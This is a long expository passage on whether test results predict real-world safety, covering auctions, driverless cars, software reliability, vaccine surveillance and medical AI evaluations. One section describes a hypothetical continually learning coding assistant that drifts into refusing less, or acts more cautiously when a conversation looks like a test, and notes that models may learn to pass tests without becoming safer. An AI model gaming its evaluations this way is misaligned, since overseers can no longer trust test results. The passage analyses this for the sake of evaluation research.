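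Some economists thought that preference reversals could happen only in laboratories. They argued that in real markets people choose repeatedly and learn from their mistakes, and traders exploit anyone who is inconsistent (arbitrage). Experimenters therefore added repetition, trading and arbitrage to the laboratory. None of these alone eliminated the reversals, but repetition and arbitrage together nearly did, so we should not expect the original result to hold in markets with both. Guala points out that the housing market is different, because most people buy or sell a house only once or twice and nobody repeatedly exploits their inconsistency. The finding that reversals nearly disappear therefore does not extend to housing.

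Guala also maintains that nobody can test a claim about external validity in the laboratory itself. The economist Martin Jones has criticised that position, and Guala (2014) defends it in *The Role of Experiments in Economics*. Each seems partly right, since an experiment can show that arbitrage matters, but somebody has to look at a particular market to find out how much arbitrage it has.

Knowing which differences to test is harder. Reiss notes that Guala at first required the experiment and the target to be similar in every relevant respect, which no animal study could satisfy. Guala later required similarity only in the respects currently known to be relevant. Investigators can meet that requirement, but it leaves out differences they have not thought of, and they may underrate those they have thought of. In 1881, for example, Pasteur foresaw possible trouble with storing the vaccine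 but wrote that it would probably be easy to solve.

### Auctions built to fit an experiment

In 1994 the US government began to auction licences to use parts of the radio spectrum, mainly for telecommunications. Earlier sales elsewhere had gone badly. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe one in New Zealand where the winner paid the second-highest bid and there was no minimum price. A student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing because nobody else had bid. In Australia an unknown bidder beat Rupert Murdoch, then failed to pay and faced no penalty.

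The American designers found arguments in economic theory both for and against open bidding. Open bidding reassures bidders that they are not overpaying, because they can see what others offer, but it also makes collusion easier. Theory did not show which effect was larger. The available models also assumed perfectly rational bidders, and hardly any covered the sale of many items at once.

The economist Charles Plott and colleagues at Caltech therefore ran small auctions in a laboratory. When the price rose steadily until only one bidder was left, some people stayed in just to make a rival pay more. They did this more when they could tell that rivals were still bidding, and even the click of a key could give that away. The effect of each rule depended on the other rules and on the software, so the team tested the whole package together, and tested it again after every significant change.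 It worked in three stages:

1. Students bid through the government's actual software, after the researchers had told them how much each licence was worth to them.
2. The researchers paid the same students to try to derail the auction, for example by withdrawing and then bidding again.
3. A separate program repeated the official software's calculations on data from these auctions, to find errors.

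The seven auctions held from 1994 to 1996 sold several thousand licences and raised $20 billion, more than anyone in government or industry had expected. It is harder to establish whether the licences went to the firms that valued them most, because firms keep their valuations secret. Prices in the real auction moved much as they had in the laboratory, where the researchers knew the valuations and could see that the outcome was efficient. Firms also resold few licences in the following years.

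*How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* (Guala, 2007) distinguishes economists who use experiments to test theories from those who use them to build markets. The second group tries to get people to behave as the design requires. On this reading, the auctions worked because the government made the real sale follow rules that had worked in the laboratory.

Two economists who worked on the auctions, Preston McAfee and John McMillan, presented them as a triumph for game theory, but Alexandrova and Northcott argue that theory contributed only ideas to test. They treat a model as a sentence with a blank in it, such as "open auctions stop bidders from overpaying under conditions ...". The experiments filled the blank with one set of rules and one piece of software that worked. The designers could not infer from a good model that its prediction would hold in the actual auction, so they had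 to establish that separately. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) similarly conclude that research has not supported the claim that economists can make their theories true by building markets to fit them.

Guala also gives experiments a central role, so the two readings largely agree about what happened. Alexandrova and Northcott add that a single rule copied from the Caltech package might not work elsewhere, because the package was transferred as a whole. In 2000 Switzerland also used open bidding with rising prices, for four licences. It allowed firms to make joint bids, the number of bidders fell from nine to four, and the licences sold for a fifteenth of what the government had hoped for. Similarly, a customer who connects the tested coding assistant to different tools has a package that nobody has tested.

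Reiss accepts that engineering seems to have worked for the American auctions, but notes that this approach helps only people designing something new, and only as far as they can reproduce the experiment's conditions. The US government could do this unusually well because firms that wanted a licence had to accept more than 130 pages of rules. Even so, students bidding for small sums differ from executives spending billions, and the method does not guarantee that such differences are harmless.

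### Approved limits on use

Engineers of automated vehicles apply the same idea by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to drive, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The manufacturer gathers its safety evidence for those conditions, and the system should not engage outside them. If conditions no longer fit the domain during a journey, the system has to hand control to a driver or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. United Nations Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, at first allowed automated lane-keeping only up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. A regulator can approve such a system without knowing how it would respond to a child on a village street. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres an hour.

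An AI developer can similarly restrict users, tools or tasks to those it has tested. Tools are the easiest to restrict, because the coding company can withhold permission to run code. It can limit users by checking who they are, though an approved programmer may share an account with someone else. Tasks are the hardest to restrict. A car can measure its own speed, but the assistant receives almost everything as text, so a program has to judge whether each request falls within the approved range. That program makes mistakes, so it needs its own test. The request also doesn't always contain the information the program needs, since a thief and a security tester may ask for the same keystroke recorder in the same words.

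### What restriction costs

Restricting how a system is used gives up some of its benefits. In the company's earlier calculation, a million requests, 600,000 of them long tasks, led to 12,400 cases of misbehaviour. If the company bans long tasks, the number falls to 400, but the company turns away those 600,000 requests. If the customers take them to a competitor whose assistant misbehaves in 3 percent of long tasks instead of 2 percent, there will be 18,400 cases in all. The restriction will have improved the company's record but added 6,000 cases overall.

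A narrower restriction, which would only stop the assistant from running code, may have fewer drawbacks. The earlier calculation gave 30,400 cases per million requests when customers let the assistant run code in four fifths of long tasks. If no customer could give that permission, and all long tasks had the 1 percent rate of those done without it, there would be 6,400. The company should test whether that rate would hold before relying on it, because the tasks done without permission may have been easier. Some programmers would also copy the code and run it themselves without reading it.

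### When conditions or the system change

Use that matches the test at first can also stop matching it over time. Customers add new tools and find new uses for old ones, and the software around the assistant changes even if the assistant does not. If a model was trained in January, its training data included nothing about a programming library released in March. Somebody therefore has to keep checking that use stays within the tested limits, as Pasteur's laboratory had to keep checking its vaccine.

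The match is harder to maintain if the system keeps learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally train a language model, freeze it, test it and release it. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, do not change as people use it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is only looking up stored text. But in continual learning, use changes the weights, so after six months customers have a different model from the one testers examined.

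The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns that complying after such a reply satisfies users, so it refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it. It might also learn more about exploiting software flaws from legitimate discussions, or learn to be more cautious when a conversation looks like a test. According to the article, continual learning was not yet in use at scale in the most advanced models as of January 2026. The mechanism is still plausible, because learning changes the same weights that produce refusals.

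Testing the model continually is not a complete answer, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. The article suggests several other measures:

- Developers could set a limit on how far the model may move from its tested state, and test it again if it goes further.
- They could log what it learns, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour.
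- They could build it so that learning cannot alter the parts that produce safe behaviour.
- Regulators could monitor it continuously instead of approving it once.

None of these is fully developed. A limit on change, for example, requires a measure of distance that reflects safety, because a small change in the weights could affect safety more than a large one. The article presents interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as more promising. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those 50 after every update. But current interpretability methods assume that the model stays the same.

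The simplest way to make deployment match the test is to stop the deployed assistant from learning. A developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model and return to it at any time. Customers would then lose whatever the assistant had learned about their work, including corrections they had made repeatedly.

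## The view that only a record of use can establish safety

Even if the coding company froze its assistant and kept every customer within the tested limits, the assistant could still cause harms too rare to have appeared in its 520 clean answers. People who hold the fifth view think that such harms appear only in large-scale use, so only a long record of use can establish that a system is safe. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often machines and software fail, came to this view through arithmetic, and drug regulators came to it after medicines that had seemed safe in trials injured patients.

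### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant responds harmfully to a share p of requests, and its answers are independent of one another. The chance of n clean answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean run counts against any value of p that would make it less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value follows in four steps:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
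3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3.
4. Therefore p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. For the company's test, that is 3/520, or 0.58 percent. The exact formula gives 0.57 percent, or one in 174, as Kaur calculates. The test result is therefore compatible with about 5,700 harmful outputs per million requests of the kind tested, though the true number may be far lower. The company would need 30,000 answers without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000, and three million to lower it to one in a million. The same limit applies to replaying recorded conversations to a new model before release.

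Test prompts are rarely independent, because testers often write them by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse another. The standard correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. If ρ is 0.1 and there are ten prompts per template, the company's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With 25 prompts per template, they are equivalent to about 153.

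The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar list with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use. The lists might resemble real attacks much more closely, but nobody has published a large collection of attacks to compare them with.

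### Software that must almost never fail

Rules for civil aircraft require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

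Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a highly reliable system to see it fail. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years of testing on a single copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

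Engineers had hoped for two shortcuts. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed its first six faults. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation standard, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. During tests of one military-style command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

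The other shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team. To show that the versions in a particular system almost never fail together, engineers would have to test them for about as long as they would test a single program.

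Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer with no prior opinion should give a system that has worked for t hours without failure a t/(t + s) chance of working for another s hours. A thousand hours without failure justify only even odds on the next thousand, and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the next million. To have even odds of a billion more hours, the observer needs a record of a billion hours without failure.

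An observer who knows something about the system's makers can do better, but usually not by much. If a development method has met its target in all ten of the projects that used it, the same kind of calculation gives it an eleven in twelve chance of doing so again. This limits how confidently anyone can presume that a new system is safe because similar ones were. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built software this reliable, they would not know it until after a very great deal of use.

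Computers have since become fast enough to simulate far more testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but say the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated test and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits others had attributed to them. How much anyone can establish before use depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

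### Driverless cars

Cars don't need to be nearly as reliable as aircraft software, but test drives can barely establish even that lower level of reliability. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. The figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

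If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before sale.

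Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, now has the largest record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. By its figures, they had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 180 crashes with any injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,020.

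The total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but those miles had to be free of deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Even if this were the only death, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate. The record is strong evidence about injuries but provides little evidence yet about deaths taken separately.

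Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in the same study Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

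A record of use covers only the places where the system was used. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to calculate one user's experience from another's. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas with little snow. It also adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive, a kind of reweighting that Pearl and Bareinboim describe. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites, and the millions of miles on city streets could not have shown that the cars handled those sites well.

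Critics also question the comparison with average human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that ordinary traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more to somebody choosing between a Waymo and a new car with automatic braking than to a city that wants to know whether Waymo will reduce injuries.

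### How much a clean test can change a belief

Engineers who distrust short tests need to say how short is too short. Kaur does this with a likelihood ratio, the measure that Liu and Fan applied to animal tests. Here it compares how probable a clean test would be under two hypotheses. Under one, the assistant is unsafe and responds harmfully to a share pᵤ of requests. Under the other, it is acceptable and does so for a smaller share pₛ. The ratio for n clean answers is

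Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

As with the animal tests, a ratio of 1 is uninformative. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence against the unsafe hypothesis. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one. The results for 520 prompts are:

| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the assistant is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |

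If an unsafe assistant produced harmful outputs at a rate of 1 percent, it would produce about five in 520 prompts. A test with no harmful outputs would therefore be surprising, and even a test with one would favour the hypothesis that the assistant is acceptable. If the unsafe assistant's rate were 0.1 percent, it would produce only about one harmful output in every two tests, so a test with none would be unremarkable.

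Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Suppose the budget allows at most 100,000 independent prompts, and a clean result is worth having only if it at least halves the odds that the assistant is unsafe. The lowest unsafe rate that meets this standard is ln 2 ÷ (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for longer lists of prompts and look for other evidence.

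The floor of 1.4 in 100,000 depends on these choices. If the company wants to cut the odds tenfold, the floor rises to 4.6 in 100,000. If "acceptable" means no harm at all instead of half the unsafe rate, the original floor falls to 0.7 in 100,000. The amount of evidence required should depend on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should want the odds cut a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1 percent and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000.

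Kaur's calculation undermines the claim that only use can establish safety, since a modest test gives good evidence about common harms if its prompts are representative of actual use. It also shows that the company could learn about rarer harms by replacing its fixed list of prompts with a skilled attacker who adapts to the assistant's answers. Suppose such an attacker succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one attempt against the assistant fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

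A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the attack succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. If an attacker succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five failed attempts can be weaker evidence than one failed attempt by an attacker that separates the two groups better. The high success rate that testers like to report is uninformative if the attack works equally well on both groups.

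Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the first, the company needs a model it already knows to be unsafe. To estimate the second, it needs one it already knows to be acceptable, and it was trying to find out whether its own model is acceptable. A hundred messages from one attacker, each building on the last reply, also count as only one attempt. A second attempt requires a different attacker or a fresh run. A discriminating test can replace a very long test, but only if the unsafe models used to calibrate it resemble the unsafe model the company might have built.

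### Watching a medicine after release

Kaur recalls that regulators treated the absence of harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety until failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Trials continued but became larger and more rigorous, and health authorities set up systems to watch for harm after a drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected harms to a central office, drug companies must by law pass on the reports they receive, and researchers investigate any suspicious pattern.

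One of these systems caught a problem with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before its release, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and American regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998.

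By July 1999 infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the national reporting system had 15 reports of intussusception. Roughly that many infants would have fallen ill in the week after a dose by coincidence, so the count alone didn't show that the vaccine was the cause. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of these infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants would have about one extra case on average, and a 37 percent chance of having none.

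Two companies that developed later rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial of more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. Even with no cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the risk of one in 10,000. Surveillance after release found a smaller risk, between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because they prevent far more illness than they cause.

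A company can limit the damage from such discoveries through staged release, in which it puts a system into use for a few people first and widens use as evidence accumulates. Suppose the coding assistant will seriously harm one customer in 10,000:

- Among the first 1,000 customers, there is about a 10 percent chance that it harms anybody.
- Among the next 30,000, there is a 95 percent chance that it harms at least one, and on average it harms three.
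- If the company had released it to a million customers at once, it would have harmed about 100.

The stages help only if the company waits long enough for harm to appear and somebody notices it. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, followed by scheduled reviews and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

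### Who takes the risk, and what the record leaves out

The first users face a risk that nobody has measured yet. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to this risk, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has not. Somebody must also decide that the system is safe enough for its first users before there is any record of use. Waymo makes that decision for each version of its software through a safety case, then uses its crash record to check whether the safety case process worked.

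Defenders can reply that some people must always be the first exposed to a new system, and that introducing it in stages keeps their number small. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society might accept less stringent requirements early in a system's life, as an open political choice about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports. Waiting also harms people. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off the road until their safety was certain would have led to about 840 more crashes with injuries. These are good replies, but anyone who makes them concedes that the decision to begin using a system rests on tests and judgement.

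They also do not cover irreversible harms. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a plan to learn from failures is unacceptable, however small the first stage. Butler and Finelli saw only two options for such software and disliked both. Engineers could accept a lower standard of reliability or give up trying to measure reliability by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the wider system so that it relies less on the software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to have a separate safeguard. If two such safeguards were independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million demands, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume independence. Similarly, the coding company's customers could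 keep backups that the assistant cannot reach, so that they have less need for proof that it never deletes their files.

Software also changes faster than its record of use grows. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix may introduce a new and worse fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. For some large programs, a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Several versions of Waymo's software contributed to its 271 million miles, so treating those miles as the record of today's version means assuming that no update made the cars much worse. An AI company that replaces its model every few months has to make a larger assumption to rely on the old model's record, because the new model may differ in ways that nobody chose.

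The best reply is that popular software builds up a record quickly. A million customers who each make ten requests a day produce three million requests in about seven hours. If all of them were harmless, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below one in a million. A company can also keep its changes small and release each one in stages. This answers the objection for harms that appear at once, but not for those that take months to appear, such as a security flaw in a customer's software that goes unnoticed until a thief finds it.

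The calculation also assumes that the company detects every harmful output. If it detects only a share d of them, n requests with no detected harm give an upper bound of about 3/(n × d) on the rate of harmful outputs. For example, if customers report only one harmful output in a hundred, a million requests without a report give an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, instead of 3 in a million.

Even road crashes, which leave wreckage and injured people, are hard to count. In its comparison with human drivers, Waymo assumes that 32 percent of their injury crashes are never reported to the police. The IIHS researchers classified Waymo's crashes by reading written descriptions, a method their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in a statement reported by CBT News that the current data collection system is not good enough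 to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Defenders can treat detection as one more thing to measure. The company could plant known harmful outputs among real ones and count how many its monitors catch to estimate d. The estimate would cover only the kinds of harm the company thinks to plant. People sometimes notice other kinds, as doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because the birth defects it caused were so unusual. But a coding assistant's mistakes may look just like a tired programmer's, and then nobody has a reason to report them.

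## How well test results have predicted AI systems in use

The five views differ partly on the factual question of how far test results usually are from results in use. Researchers have measured both for some AI systems. Many of these measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare a program's predictions with hospital records of what happened to each patient.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

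Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Developers usually report the accuracy of such programs as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. When a team at the University of Michigan published a check on 38,455 hospital admissions in 2021, the figure was 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and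 Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the Michigan team's other results, which imply that out of every 1,000 patients:

- 66 had sepsis. The program alerted staff to 22 of them and missed 44.
- 934 did not have sepsis. The program raised a false alarm for about 159 of them.

About one alert in eight was correct. Patel and colleagues combined this check with two others, covering 922,754 patients in all, and got an average of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two where sepsis was most common had the lowest figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wider range for outside checks, from 0.47 to 0.83.

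Part of the explanation is that these hospitals' patients were unlike those at the hospitals where Epic had developed the program. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also suspect two faults in the original test. The program treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A program that relies on those orders can look accurate while flagging patients whose doctors already suspect an infection. Epic had also compared the scores with a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. If these suspicions are right, Epic's test overstated how accurate the program was to begin with.

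Epic sells other prediction programs, and Patel and colleagues looked for every published outside check of them:

| What the program predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Number of outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
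| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |

If the middle of Epic's range is used for the sepsis program, the average loss across the six programs is about 0.08. The sepsis program lost almost twice that, so judging by it alone would overstate the average loss. The deterioration program, which has the most outside studies, lost almost nothing on average, but its results ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital. A hospital that installs it therefore cannot assume that its own figure will be near 0.79.

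### Tuning the alarm to each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis program. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally, on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic changed the program to suit the hospital, whereas people who hold the fourth view would change the hospital instead.

Wong and colleagues followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on. Epic had reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version scored 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four systems. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, did worse at every site, scoring from 0.65 to 0.84. This is among the best published cases of a medical AI system's test results holding up in use, but it came after the first failure had been studied and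 the program had been fitted to each site.

The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert level to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That level was a score of 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The study also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, which excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site.

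How researchers count also affects the size of the gap. Michigan's 0.82 is for whole hospital visits. It falls to 0.75 if each score has to predict whether sepsis will begin in the next four hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know. Under this study's rules, the old version reached 0.84 at one site, slightly above the range Epic had reported for it.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

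### Chatbots and the people who consult them

The sepsis program reads its inputs from hospital records, but a medical chatbot depends on what its user decides to type. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

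The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and to simulated patients, which were language models told to act as people without medical knowledge and consult the chatbot.

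| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the fourth group, who had no assigned chatbot, did no worse than the other three groups at choosing what to do, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

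The models' knowledge was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of them, so roughly 26 points of the loss occurred before the chatbot made its suggestions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The rest of the loss occurred after the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

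The gap therefore comes from two of the four differences between test and use. The inputs were worse, and the surroundings included a person who had to understand the answer and act on it. Part of the gap in naming conditions may also come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it listed any relevant condition. People listed only 1.3 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to be right. The gap in choosing a course of action, about 12 points, is not affected by this scoring rule and may be the fairer measure.

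Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted the failure. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from a popular medical exam question set. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of the people using that model got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients predicted real users' results little better. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. Their results for naming conditions had no relationship with those of real people. A company could not have predicted what its users would do by reweighting the results of either test, because neither contained the necessary information.

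The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher when tested alone. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores would help the people using them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the problem a "preformulation gap".

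### Trained users and live clinics

Other trials with real users have had better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave half of 68 medical students a language model to help them diagnose patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Those students put the right diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the others. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. The students probably knew which details to give the model and could recognise a good suggestion, unlike the public in the Oxford experiment. However, Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists, despite their training, read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases.

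Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms before an appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested it with real patients at an American primary care clinic while clinicians watched and could intervene. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety in 98 conversations. They flagged one invented statement and clarified something in five cases. By the rule of three, the absence of safety stops is compatible with up to about 3 percent of conversations being dangerous. The study had no comparison group, and it provides little evidence about AMIE's safety without a clinician watching.

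The largest of these trials took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers an AI assistant that commented on their notes as they wrote them. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Earlier tests on written cases had suggested that language models could match or exceed health workers at some kinds of diagnosis.

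Consistent with that promise, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes among officers with the assistant. But the patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the assistant and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

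Experts also examined 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and 42 unsafe to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. As in the Oxford experiment, the advice was much better than people's use of it.

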